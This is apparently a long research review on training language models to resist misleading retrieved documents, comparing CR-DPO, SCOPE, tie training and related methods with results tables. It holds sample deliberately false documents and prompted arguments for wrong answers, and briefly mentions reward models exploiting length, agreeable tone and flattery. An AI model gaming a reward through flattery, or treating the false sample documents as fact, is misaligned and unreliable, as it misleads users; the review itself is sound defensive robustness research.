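When the responses include reasoning, the words of that reasoning contribute directly to the margin. If the chosen response points out that 1955 to 1976 is 21 years, while the rejected one accepts Philadelphia because the document is detailed, training makes comparing the dates more likely and appealing to detail less likely. Pairs of bare answers can't do this. Reasoning also lets researchers see whether the model mentions relevant facts.

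It doesn't guarantee that the model uses those facts to decide. A chosen response might open by saying that the model's own answer is more reliable. The model could then learn to produce that opening whenever the document has a certain style, and fill in a justification afterwards. Conversely, the model could state sound facts and then give the wrong answer, as in the Daley example.

What a preference pair teaches depends on how researchers label it. Pang and colleagues chose solutions by their final answers and did not measure whether the steps were correct, so a solution with a faulty step could count as chosen if it still reached the right answer. Huang and colleagues told the model which answer was right, so its reasoning shows what a good justification looks like, but the model did not have to work out which source to trust.

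Some evidence suggests that shortcuts affect the answer more than the reasoning. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, trained a model on artificial problems in which a shortcut determined the label in 70% of the examples. In one task, the model had to say whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether the first was at least 5. They found that examples that encouraged the shortcut changed the model mostly through the words of the answer and much less through the words of the reasoning. This suggests that training on the reasoning could help, but the model had only 3.2 million parameters, and they used supervised training instead of DPO.

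### Why preference training picks up surface cues

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the document's style can help distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one only in combination with whether each response agrees with the document. For example, if every false text sounds like an advertisement and no true text does, then only rejected responses agree with a text that sounds like an advertisement.

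Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed what DPO does with features like this, which go with the preferred response in training but don't make it better. They used a simplified model that scores each response by adding up weighted features, and they assumed that margins stay small. Take one feature that measures quality and one that is only a cue. Let *c* be the average lead of chosen over rejected responses in quality, *s* their average lead in the cue, and *ρ* the average product of the two differences, with each difference scaled so that its average square is one. The weight that DPO ends up adding to the cue is then

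cue weight = (2/β) × (s − ρc) / (1 − ρ²)

The cue can gain weight in two ways. It may be more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, which makes *s* positive, and DPO then starts to learn it from the first step. Or it may be no more common in chosen responses but still be associated with quality, and the ρc term then gives it a misleading weight. The number of training pairs does not appear in the formula, so collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't help.

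Moya and colleagues say that the cue "generically" gets a nonzero weight, but there are exceptions. The weight is zero when the cue's lead is exactly what its association with quality would produce (s = ρc). This happens, for example, if the model has a perfect signal of which answer is right, because the cue then adds nothing. A cue's correlation with quality is therefore not enough by itself to make DPO rely on the cue in the long run.

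In knowledge conflicts, however, the model has no perfect signal, since its confidence only partly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose confidence points to the right answer in 75% of the training pairs, a style cue does so in 90%, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the cue is right three times out of four, so a model that fits the training data as well as possible will follow the cue. On new text where the cue is unrelated to which of the two answers is right, that model will be right only half the time, although following its confidence would still have been right 75% of the time.

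Moya and colleagues tested their theory on Llama-3.2-1B by training it to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, but irrelevant details such as lobby size had a 0.99 correlation with quality in the training data. The model chose correctly 92% of the time while that correlation held, 74% when the researchers removed it and 64% when they reversed it. The model had very little chance to learn which details were relevant from data this strongly correlated, so the drop in accuracy may be smaller with natural data.

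*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) derives a similar result for recommendation systems, where the weight of a spurious feature grows as DPO training continues. Using a separate reward model instead of DPO does not avoid the problem, since *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* describes reward models that exploit length, an agreeable tone and flattery.

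### Ties as a remedy

Moya and colleagues propose adding *ties*, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in the cue. A coin flip decides which response counts as chosen. If the model favours one response by a margin of 0.5, its loss is 0.474 when the label agrees and 0.974 when it does not, an average of 0.724. With no preference the loss is 0.693, so training on ties pushes the model towards indifference. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, explain that a tie constrains the model more tightly than an ordinary pair because it requires two scores to be equal, while an ordinary pair only requires one to be higher.

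When ties with strongly contrasting irrelevant details made up 30% of the hotel data, accuracy rose from 64% to 87% with the association reversed and stayed at 92% with it intact. Ties with little contrast raised accuracy with the association reversed only to 77%, so the gain did not come just from having more data. In a separate test on a small neural network, accuracy with reversed cues stayed near 25% as the number of ordinary training pairs increased from 2,000 to 128,000, but reached about 70% when training included ties.

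One commenter on the post objected that this seemed like cheating, since it removes the correlation from the dataset, and asked how it would help when judges can only see whether a response looks good. Thornley and colleagues replied that ties affect what a model learns from correct labels but don't fix wrong ones. If the best available judgement comes from a careful reviewer, ties can make the model rely less on what looks good to a careless reviewer, but they can't correct the careful reviewer's mistakes. For factual questions, this is more of a problem for the reasoning than for the answers, because annotators can check the answers but will find it harder to tell whether two arguments are equally good.

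*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of ties needed by picking those where the model most strongly preferred one of two equally good responses. In a version of the hotel test with the association reversed, 500 such ties gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. The paper leaves open how to construct reliable ties for natural data.

### Cues in the responses

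The responses can also contain cues, especially when different models or prompts produce the chosen and rejected ones. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied datasets in which a larger model writes every chosen response and a smaller one writes every rejected response. If the two write independently, the share of pairs in which a single feature identifies the chosen response is

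accuracy = ½ + ½ × |rate in chosen − rate in rejected|

where a tie on the feature counts as half. If 80% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones use bullet points, for example, bullet points alone identify the chosen response 75% of the time.

For answers to mathematics problems from two such pairs of models, a classifier that used only formatting reached an AUROC of 0.83 for one pair and 1.00 for the other. Training a small model, OLMo2-1B, on data from single pairs changed its average benchmark score by −0.1 points, while training it on data from many models with an AI judge raised the score by 4.8 points. Drawing responses from more models without a judge improved the average for three of the four models tested. Curci and colleagues did not alter the formatting directly, so their evidence that it caused the poor results is indirect.

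Their formula is relevant to how Sun and colleagues reuse one pair of responses under all four contexts. Reusing the pair keeps the question and topic constant, but any difference between the two responses then predicts the label in all four contexts. The chosen response is usually one the model wrote with no context, and the rejected response is one it wrote with misleading text in the context. If rejected responses mention the text more often, the model can lower its loss by learning not to mention it. Huang and colleagues have the same model write both responses with a context present, which removes this difference, though the prompts that elicit good and bad reasoning may cause others.

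Preference training can also go wrong when a rejected response contains correct information. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, trained models to recall facts from documents they had already learned. The chosen response was a reference answer and the rejected one was the model's own, which was factually correct in about two thirds of the pairs. Plain DPO made these correct answers less likely because their style differed from the reference, and it did not improve accuracy.

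Yamamoto and Kawahara had another model identify the pairs in which both answers were right, and reversed the preference in those. They weighted the reversed pairs so that the two groups' effects on style would cancel. For example, if two pairs in five have a factual difference, the other three each get a weight of 2/3. Accuracy then improved. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and it assumes that chosen and rejected responses differ in style in the same way throughout the data.

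The same problem can arise within a single response that includes written reasoning. If Llama-3-8B's response about Daley were the rejected response in a pair, plain DPO would lower the probability of the whole text, including the correct dates, unless the chosen response stated the same dates and raised their probability again.

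## Training experiments on written reasoning about confidence

Huang and colleagues tested Confidence Reasoning Direct Preference Optimization (CR-DPO) on Llama-3-8B, which in the Daley example recalled the right facts but still gave the false document's answer. The model writes two arguments about the same question and document, one for the right answer and one for the wrong answer. DPO then makes the argument for the right answer more likely relative to the other. Because the model writes both arguments, the researchers need only questions with known answers and documents known to be true or false.

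### The procedure

Each question comes with a known answer, a true document and a false one. The steps are as follows.

1. Ask the model the question with no document, and check its internal answer against the known one.
2. If the internal answer is right, use the false document. If it is wrong, use the true document. Either way, exactly one of the two sources is right.
3. Tell the model truthfully which source is right and ask it to argue for that source's answer. This argument is the chosen response.
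4. Show the model the same question and document, but tell it that the other source is right. The argument it now writes is the rejected response.
5. Discard the example if the chosen response does not end with the right answer.
6. Sample a second pair in the same way, using a different prompt and different worked examples.
7. Remove the hint about which source is right, and train the model on the pairs with the DPO loss plus the likelihood term.

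One worked example in the researchers' prompts uses the question "Who won Super Bowl XX?" The internal answer, the Chicago Bears, is correct, so step 2 requires a false document. In that document, the New England Patriots beat the Bears 46–10 on January 26, 1986, at the Louisiana Superdome. The score, date and venue are correct, and only the teams are swapped.

To produce the chosen response, the researchers tell the model that its own answer is correct and the document's is deceptive. In the sample argument, the model cites the Bears' dominant 1985 season and strong defence, notes that the document contradicts this, and ends with "Chicago Bears". To produce the rejected response, they tell the model that its answer is wrong and the document's is correct. The model might then write that it had mixed up the two teams, that a document with an exact score and venue is probably reliable, and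 that the answer is the New England Patriots.

In step 5, a program checks that the end of the chosen response contains more than half of the right answer's tokens. The section it checks is three times as long as the answer, so for "Chicago Bears" it looks for both words among the last six. Huang and colleagues describe no such check on rejected responses. If the model ignored the false hint and argued for the Bears, its argument would still count as rejected, and training would make the model less likely to produce that correct argument.

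The training prompt contains the question, the model's answer, the document and the document's answer, and mentions only that the document may be true or false. The researchers test the model with the ExplicitSCR procedure, so only the model's weights have changed.

When the internal answer is wrong, the two hints swap roles. In another worked example, the question is when surgeons first used a robot. The internal answer is 1995, but a true document describes a robotic arm used in a brain biopsy in 1985. In the chosen argument, the model writes that it was thinking of the da Vinci system from the 1990s, which seems too advanced to have been the first surgical robot. It accepts the document based on its prior knowledge of the subject as well as the detail in the text.

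Every question has both a true and a false document, so step 2 removes none of them. A question's pair contains the false document if the model's internal answer is right and the true document if it is wrong. If Llama-3-8B knew the same share of answers in the training questions as in the test questions, about 60% of the pairs contained false documents. This selection also means that the InternalConf shortcut of judging only the internal answer would fit every pair.

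### Data and settings

Huang and colleagues used 5,000 questions each from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and RedditQA, and 2,895 from PopQA, for a total of 17,895. When they sampled one pair for each question, the filter removed 375 chosen responses, or 2.1%. Annotators verified the RedditQA test questions but not the training questions, so some posts treated as false in the training data may be true.

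The researchers trained the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each large weight matrix it adapts. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose width is the *rank*. At rank 8, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 trainable numbers, while the matrix itself has about 16.8 million. The researchers consider training on this scale unlikely to add much new knowledge to the model, so any improvement should come mainly from better use of its existing knowledge.

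Training ran for five epochs, or passes through the data, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 16 pairs per update. β was 0.1, and α, the weight of the likelihood term, was 1. Prompts could have at most 600 tokens, and prompt and response together at most 900. The three worked examples in the ExplicitSCR prompt would not fit within these limits, so training probably left them out.

### Results on the training datasets

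CR-DPO raised Llama-3-8B's average situated faithfulness score from 53.5% to 62.4% across all six question sets, including two that the model did not train on. The ceiling was 73.7%, so training closed a little under half of the gap. InternalConf scored 58.7% without training, and 60.8% after the researchers calibrated its confidence values on up to 100 extra questions from each set.

The table gives the scores, in per cent, for new questions from the four training datasets.

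| Question set | Untrained ExplicitSCR | InternalConf | Calibrated InternalConf | CR-DPO | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.4 | 73.8 | 71.7 | 73.2 | 84.9 |
| PopQA | 58.2 | 58.5 | 62.5 | 66.0 | 71.5 |
| Natural Questions | 49.7 | 51.3 | 53.5 | 56.2 | 71.4 |
| RedditQA | 65.1 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 79.6 | 88.4 |
| Average | 58.4 | 65.2 | 66.1 | 68.8 | 79.0 |

The 8.9-point gain over the untrained model is much too large to be chance, but the 1.6-point lead over the calibrated rule is less certain. By a rough calculation, the standard error of such a difference on about 1,700 test questions is around one point. CR-DPO also learned from nearly 18,000 labelled questions, while the rule needed only a few hundred. On TriviaQA, the untrained rule did slightly better than CR-DPO.

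Separating true documents from false ones shows more clearly what the training changed. These are averages over the same four datasets, in per cent.

| Method | True-context accuracy | False-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 92.9 | 12.0 |
| Untrained ExplicitSCR | 83.0 | 33.6 |
| InternalConf | 76.8 | 53.7 |
| Calibrated InternalConf | 82.5 | 49.7 |
| CR-DPO | 84.6 | 52.8 |

CR-DPO raised false-context accuracy by 19 points over the untrained model and did not lower true-context accuracy. The trained model still used documents, answering 84.6% of these questions correctly with true documents but only 58.0% with none. On PopQA, its accuracy was 89.3% with true documents and 42.7% with false ones, almost the same as the 43.0% it scored without documents. On the Daley question it now answered Chicago, because Daley's years in office there add up to 21, although it also misdated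 his son's time as mayor.

However, CR-DPO was about 8 points less accurate than the plain prompt on true documents. Based on these averages, CR-DPO would beat the plain prompt only if more than about 17% of documents were false. If one document in twenty were false, the plain prompt would get about 89% of the questions right and CR-DPO about 83%. The high share of false documents in the training data suits a test in which half the documents are false better than it suits a reliable document collection.

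### Training without written reasoning

Huang and colleagues changed one part of CR-DPO at a time to find out which parts mattered. They started from a simpler version with one pair of arguments per question, which scored 61.5% on average. The losses below are relative to that version. The last two rows describe models trained only on TriviaQA.

| Training | TriviaQA | PopQA | Natural Questions | RedditQA | Average of all six sets |
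|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-DPO, two pairs per question | 73.2 | 66.0 | 56.2 | 79.6 | 62.4 |
| CR-DPO, one pair per question | 68.4 | 65.4 | 54.9 | 76.7 | 61.5 |
| DPO on answers without reasoning | 71.2 | 60.5 | 38.7 | 72.8 | 54.1 |
| SFT on the chosen arguments | 59.4 | 53.7 | 48.2 | 76.8 | 56.1 |
| TriviaQA only, own arguments | 68.5 | 64.5 | 47.9 | 69.3 | 57.0 |
| TriviaQA only, GPT-4o's arguments | 68.7 | 62.5 | 46.3 | 67.9 | 55.3 |

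Removing the written reasoning lowered the average by 7.5 points. The researchers attribute this to the model having to infer the principles behind the final answers, whereas written arguments provide examples of good reasoning. On Natural Questions, the score fell to 38.7%, about 12 points below what Llama-3-8B scored with the ImplicitSCR prompt and no training. If the only problem were that learning is harder, one would expect a smaller improvement over the untrained model, not a lower score. On TriviaQA, training on answers alone worked better than training on one pair of arguments.

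Part of this pattern is consistent with the model distrusting all documents. A model that ignored every document would score its closed-book accuracy, which was 69.7% on TriviaQA, 42.7% on Natural Questions and 76.7% on RedditQA. The model trained without reasoning scored within 4 points of each of these. On PopQA, however, it scored well above the closed-book accuracy of 43.0%, so it had not learned to ignore all documents. Huang and colleagues do not report separate results for true and false documents here, so it is unclear whether the model rejected too many documents or misjudged which ones to trust.

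The two versions also get different information. The CR-DPO model gets its internal answer and the document's answer side by side before it decides, while the version without reasoning uses the ImplicitSCR prompt, which includes neither answer. A cleaner test would give both models the two answers and have only one of them write an argument.

The balance between the likelihood and DPO terms of the loss probably changed too. The loss divides the likelihood term by the length of the chosen response, so that term's strength is 0.005 for a 200-token argument and 0.33 for a three-token answer. The DPO term starts at 0.05 in both cases. Unless the researchers adjusted α, the version without reasoning was mostly supervised training on short answers, with a small preference term added.

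*Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), a study of models that consult one another, offers some independent support for the researchers' explanation. It reports that rewarding only outcomes was not enough to teach models when to trust their peers. The models relied too heavily on other models' opinions, even when those opinions contradicted their own knowledge. This supports giving more detailed feedback than a final verdict, but the study does not isolate the effect of writing out an argument.

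Huang and colleagues also tried to improve Llama-3-8B's judgement of its own answers without written reasoning. They fine-tuned it to label each internal answer true or false, then kept the answers it labelled true and used the document for the rest. This method scored 71.6% on TriviaQA, 60.7% on PopQA and 55.7% on Natural Questions. CR-DPO scored less than 2 points higher on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and about 5 points higher on PopQA.

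The same model's score on RedditQA fell from 75.6% to 51.7%, and it labelled 87% of its own correct answers false. The paper lists RedditQA among the training sets for this experiment but then discusses it as unseen, so it is unclear whether the model had trained on it. CR-DPO avoided this collapse. Training on a single true-or-false label can bias the model heavily towards one value, whereas CR-DPO also trains it to consider the document before choosing a label.

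### Imitation instead of preference pairs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen arguments lowered the average by 5.5 points. CR-DPO's likelihood term already trains the model to imitate the chosen argument, so this comparison mainly measures what the contrast with the rejected one adds. SFT made the model slightly worse on TriviaQA, PopQA and Natural Questions than it was before training. Among the training datasets, it improved the model only on RedditQA, where it matched CR-DPO with one pair.

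Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, because SFT trains the model on only one correct line of reasoning for each question. Overfitting usually does the most damage on unfamiliar data, but the loss averaged 6.8 points on the four training datasets and only 2.8 on the two unseen ones. The test questions were new in both cases, so the model could still have overfitted to individual training questions, but the results are not evidence that it had become too specialised in its training datasets.

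They also describe DPO as letting the model explore different reasoning paths through reinforcement learning. This exploration happens only while the researchers are collecting arguments. Training then uses a fixed set of preferences, as Sun and colleagues note of such methods generally, and the model does not try out new arguments and learn from the results.

Adding a second pair of arguments for each question raised scores by an average of 2.4 points on the training datasets and lowered them by 2.2 points on the unseen ones, based on the paper's individual scores. The paper's text gives these changes as 2.2 and 0.5 points, which does not match those scores. The loss on the unseen datasets is small enough to be chance. But if variety prevented overfitting, the second pair should have helped most on those datasets, and there was no sign that it did.

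A more likely explanation is that the rejected argument shows the model which decision to avoid. Both arguments discuss the same question and document, and they may share much of their wording. SFT mostly trains the model to reproduce the chosen argument's wording, and only a few of those words may express the decision about what to trust. DPO raises the probability of the chosen argument relative to the rejected one, so it depends on the places where they differ. Nobody has tested this explanation on CR-DPO, for example by checking which words change most in probability.

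Other experiments suggest that the advantage of preference pairs varies. Sun and colleagues compared SFT with their own DPO-based method on the same prompts and chosen responses. Their method reached an overall accuracy of 92.0%, against 91.0% for SFT, with Qwen3-4B, and 71.7%, against 67.9%, with Llama-3.2-3B. In mathematics, *ScRPO* (2025) reports that SFT and DPO both lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores on difficult tests. SFT lowered its score by 5.9 points on AMC, a school competition, and DPO lowered it by 4.5 points on AIME 2024, a harder one. Preference pairs alone therefore do not protect a model from overfitting.

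### The model's own arguments or GPT-4o's

Huang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B scored an average of 1.7 points higher across six question sets when trained on its own arguments than when trained on those of GPT-4o, a stronger model. Both copies were trained only on TriviaQA. The copy trained on GPT-4o's arguments scored 1.4 to 2.9 points lower on five of the sets and 0.2 points higher on TriviaQA.

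The researchers think that GPT-4o's arguments rely on facts Llama-3-8B does not know. For example, GPT-4o might reject a false document by citing the date of an obscure election. If Llama-3-8B never learned that date, it can't check it, and training may teach it to produce specific dates whether or not it knows the right ones. When Llama-3-8B writes its own arguments, it is more likely to use facts that it can recall later.

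The results partly fit this explanation. The loss was largest on ClashEval, where Llama-3-8B can answer the fewest questions from memory, and there was no loss on TriviaQA, where it can answer many. But TriviaQA was also the only dataset used in this training, so familiarity could also explain the pattern. Counting the invented facts in the two models' arguments would have been a more direct test, but the researchers did not do this.

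The difference may not be reliable either. If the source of the arguments didn't matter and each dataset was equally likely to favour either one, at least five of the six would favour Llama's own arguments about one time in nine. The researchers report one result for each version and no measure of how much results vary between training runs. An unusually good or bad run could move a model's scores on several datasets in the same direction. The experiment gives little reason to pay for GPT-4o's arguments, but it is only weak evidence that they do harm.

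### Limits of the design

CR-DPO's results come from a single model, Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was released in 2024. It had much to gain because it reasoned poorly before CR-DPO training. The researchers did not train GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, which already reasoned better about conflicts, so it is uncertain how much the method would improve a stronger model.

The questions have short answers, and the model gets one document at a time. Huang and colleagues point out that in a longer answer, a document may match the model's knowledge on some points and contradict it on others. A search system may also return several documents that contradict one another. CR-DPO's prompt compares one internal answer with one document answer, so it would need changes for either case. The method is also slower than answering directly because the model has to write two answers and then an argument.

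Step 2 of the procedure never produces an example in which both the model's own answer and the document are wrong, though such cases are common at test time. On the four training datasets, Llama-3-8B lacks the answer to 42% of the questions on average, and the document may be false for those questions too. Training has taught the model to treat one of the two answers as always right, so it may argue confidently for a wrong one. The situated faithfulness score does not discourage this, because it gives no credit for "I don't know".

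One remedy would be to add a third possible response and reward it when neither source is good enough. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) does something similar with reinforcement learning. When the context contains enough information, a correct answer earns the highest reward, and even a wrong answer earns more than declining. When the context is insufficient, the model is rewarded for declining and penalized for answering. Using this scheme in CR-DPO would require a further change, because a model should still answer from memory when it knows the answer and the document is false.

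The model also writes its training arguments after it is given the verdict, so they may teach it to justify a choice but not how to make one. It is therefore unclear whether the arguments determine the choice at test time. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) finds that models' written reasoning about such conflicts stays very similar even when they reach opposite decisions.

### Replications and later methods

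No independent group appears to have published a replication of CR-DPO. Huang and colleagues released their data and code, and the trained weights are public. A stored copy of the model's Hugging Face page, *Llama 3 8B CR DPO*, lists eight downloads in the preceding month. The prompts in the paper are a better guide for replication than the page's summary of the method, which could suggest that the rejected argument comes from a different, incorrect document. In the paper, both arguments concern the same document and only the hint changes.

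Sun and colleagues compared SCOPE with four other approaches but not with CR-DPO, so their results do not show which of the two works better. A fair comparison would retrain CR-DPO on the same base model as its competitors. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) retrains TCR, another method for handling knowledge conflicts, in this way, using the original recipe on Llama-3.1-8B. The replication is not exact because the training texts come from Qwen instead of GPT-4o. Replacing GPT-4o with Qwen would matter more for CR-DPO's false documents, many of which GPT-4o wrote, than for its arguments, which the trained model writes itself.

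Several later projects pursue the same goal with other methods. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) uses reinforcement learning with three objectives: answering correctly without context, answering correctly from context, and returning to correct internal knowledge when the context is misleading. The first objective gives the model direct practice at recalling facts, which CR-DPO's pairs do not. *FAITH* (2026) trains one model to match its responses to what it knows and another to correct possible errors using retrieved text.

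Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Reasoning Logic to Resolve Explicit Knowledge Conflicts*, report that a 7-billion-parameter model enhanced with their method, KCR, outperformed comparison systems that used GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. This supports the broader idea that a small model can learn to reason much better about conflicting information. It does not confirm CR-DPO's specific use of hints and paired arguments, for which the evidence still comes from one group's experiments with one model.

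## Training experiments with four matched versions of each question

SCOPE (Selective Context Preference Optimization) uses mistakes that a model makes without being asked to, whereas CR-DPO asks the model to argue for a wrong answer. Sun and colleagues find questions that the model gets wrong when they add misleading text, and pair each wrong response with a correct one. They then train the model to prefer the correct response in the same four versions of each question that MIST uses, which have misleading, correct, irrelevant or no context. They want the model to resist misleading text without distrusting all other text.

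### The procedure

Sun and colleagues began with 5,000 questions that are not in MIST and prepared four versions of each. They carried out the following steps separately for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B.

1. Run the untrained model on the misleading version. If the answer is wrong, keep the question and use this response as the rejected one.
2. Run the model on the question with no context. If the answer is right, use this response as the chosen one.
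3. If that response is wrong or malformed, give the model the misleading version again with a private diagnostic note. If the answer is now right, use this response as the chosen one.
4. Discard incomplete or overlong responses, and any that give away the existence of the note.
5. Attach the same pair of responses to all four versions, without the note, and train the model with the DPO loss.

The pack-price question from MIST illustrates this, although it is a test question and was not in the training data. The rejected response would be the one where Qwen3-4B followed the solutions PDF and picked the 3-pack. The chosen response would be the one it wrote without the PDF, where it correctly picked the 24-pack. Training would then favour the 24-pack response in all four versions, whichever answer the PDF marks.

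The loss is the average over the four versions, so each has equal weight:

loss = ¼ × [L(no context) + L(misleading) + L(correct) + L(irrelevant)]

Each L is the ordinary DPO loss for the pair when the prompt contains that version of the question. All four terms start at the same value and have equal influence on the first update. But before training, the model usually answers three of the four versions correctly, so most of the early training reinforces correct answers it already gives.

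This procedure produced pairs for 1,393 questions with Qwen3-4B and 2,360 with Llama-3.2-3B. Each pair had four versions, giving 5,572 and 9,440 training examples. For Qwen3-4B, 1,311 of the chosen responses came from the question with no context and 82 from the private note. Llama-3.2-3B needed the note for 887 of its 2,360 questions. Both models trained for 300 updates with β = 0.1 and rank-64 LoRA adapters. Most runs took about three hours on eight GPUs.

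### Results on MIST

Sun and colleagues compared SCOPE with four alternatives:

- A warning in the prompt tells the untrained model that external context may be unreliable, and that it should solve the problem itself if the two conflict.
- SFT uses the same four versions and chosen responses as SCOPE but no rejected responses.
- Misleading-only DPO uses SCOPE's pairs with the misleading version alone.
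- On-policy self-distillation trains the model on its own fresh attempts, with feedback on its mistakes.

The table shows the results on MIST's 1,000 questions as percentages. The last column, SC2W, is the correct-to-wrong rate, so lower is better.

| Model and method | No context | Misleading | Correct | Irrelevant | Average | SC2W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 86.9 | 35.0 |
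| Warning in the prompt | 92.8 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 90.9 | 18.3 |
| SFT | 93.4 | 81.0 | 96.7 | 92.8 | 91.0 | 17.4 |
| Misleading-only DPO | 91.7 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 19.1 |
| Self-distillation | 93.2 | 80.3 | 95.9 | 91.2 | 90.2 | 20.1 |
| SCOPE | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 94.3 | 92.0 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 69.3 | 67.9 | 31.5 |
| Warning in the prompt | 69.0 | 62.0 | 77.2 | 71.1 | 69.8 | 21.6 |
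| SFT | 67.5 | 61.7 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 67.9 | 20.4 |
| Misleading-only DPO | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 70.6 | 65.3 | 23.3 |
| Self-distillation | 63.0 | 51.7 | 73.7 | 63.7 | 63.0 | 34.1 |
| SCOPE | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 71.6 | 71.7 | 20.6 |

SCOPE cut Qwen3-4B's correct-to-wrong rate by more than half, from 35.0% to 16.3%. Llama-3.2-3B's rate fell by about a third, to 20.6%. Before training, Qwen3-4B answered 331 questions correctly on its own but incorrectly when given misleading text. After SCOPE training, it answered 188 of them correctly despite the misleading text. Accuracy on the other three versions stayed the same or rose slightly.

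SCOPE training restored the correct answer to a question about two subscription plans. Plan A costs $16 a month, and Plan B costs $13 a month plus a $30 signup fee. The question asks how much the cheaper plan saves over 15 months, and the misleading version includes a reference sentence giving the answer as $45. The untrained model multiplied the $3 monthly difference by 15, left out the fee, and wrote that its result matched the reference answer. After training, the model compared the totals of $240 and $225 and answered $15. But on a question about splitting a restaurant bill, the trained model still accepted a wrong total from a search snippet.

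### Comparison with a warning and with imitation

Adding a warning to the prompt, which requires no training or labelled questions, raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on misleading text from 62.5% to 80.2%, nearly as much as SCOPE did. All five methods ended between 80.2% and 81.0%, too close to rank. SCOPE's advantage on this model was on the other three versions of each question, where it beat the warning by 0.3 to 2.2 points and SFT by 1.4 to 1.6 points.

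On Qwen3-4B, SFT is slightly more accurate than SCOPE on misleading text, but SCOPE has a lower correct-to-wrong rate because that rate covers only questions the model gets right without context. The SCOPE model answered about 79.5% of all questions correctly both without context and with misleading context, compared with 77.1% for SFT. SFT's higher accuracy on misleading text comes from questions it answered correctly only when that text was present, which is more likely a sign of instability than of good judgement.

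A developer could easily remove part of SCOPE's lead over the warning by adding the warning only when the prompt contains outside text. The researchers evidently also included it on questions with no context, since it lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on them from 94.5% to 92.8%. Without the warning, accuracy on those questions would be 94.5%, half a point below SCOPE's. The comparison also doesn't include a SCOPE-trained model with a warning in its prompt.

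On Llama-3.2-3B, SCOPE's lead was larger. It beat SFT by 6.5 points with correct context and by 4.5 points with no context. In both versions, SFT made the model less accurate than it had been before training. The gap between SCOPE and the warning was smaller, at 2.8 and 3.0 points.

Other experiments show that warnings have limits. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, told small models that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a certain option was correct. They measured the change in that option's log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability that the model chooses the option as its final answer. The dog's opinion raised the log-odds by at least 2 on average in Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4 E2B, enough to turn a 25% chance into about 71%. When the researchers placed such hints in a mock retrieved passage, an explicit warning not to trust it reduced the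 shift by about 1 to 2, but the shift remained well above zero.

The wording of an instruction matters too. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models text that was true but about the wrong year, place or entity. For example, a question about California's minimum wage in 2015 might come with the figure for 2016. When told to use only applicable context and otherwise abstain, the models chose the wrong answer supported by the text about half as often, mainly because they abstained much more. Their accuracy fell even when the prompt also contained the correct text. In their warning, Sun and colleagues told the model to solve the problem itself, which may be why the warning reduced accuracy only slightly.

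### One training run per method

Sun and colleagues trained each model once with each method, using a single random seed. The margins of error they give for SCOPE, typically about one percentage point, reflect only the choice of test questions, not how much the results would change if they repeated the training.

That variation can be large. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, which sets the adapter's starting values and the order of the data. On the same 1,000 questions, the three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The weakest one did not put its answer on the requested final line 41% of the time. The MIST scorer likewise counts an answer it cannot parse as wrong, so formatting errors could lower a method's accuracy in all four versions.

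SCOPE's results probably vary less than this, because its learning rate was one fortieth of the Greek experiment's and its pairs come largely from the model's own ordinary responses. But even modest variation would make the smaller comparisons uncertain. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of one point, a 90% chance of confirming a true two-point lead would require five or six runs of each method. Variation of that size could not explain the fall in Qwen3-4B's correct-to-wrong rate from 35.0% to 16.3%, but SCOPE's one-point lead over SFT in average accuracy on the same model could disappear if the runs were repeated.

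### Training on misleading text alone

Misleading-only DPO lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy with correct context from 78.5% to 56.4%, although the model's accuracy on misleading text was about the same as with SCOPE. A test with only plain and misleading questions would not have revealed this drop.

If the trained model had ignored the text, it would have scored 70.9% with correct context, the same as with no context. Instead, it gave wrong answers to at least 145 questions that it had answered correctly without context, even though the text supported the right answer. It had apparently learned to avoid whatever answer the text suggested. That strategy fits every misleading-only pair, because the rejected response always follows the text. Qwen3-4B did not do this, and still scored 3.7 points higher with correct context than with none. It may have needed the shortcut less because it can work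 out most of the answers itself.

Both methods ran for 300 updates, but misleading-only DPO had a quarter as many examples, so it repeated each misleading pair about four times as often. That repetition could have caused some of the damage. Training on misleading pairs for only 75 updates would help separate the effect of repetition from the effect of leaving out the other three versions.

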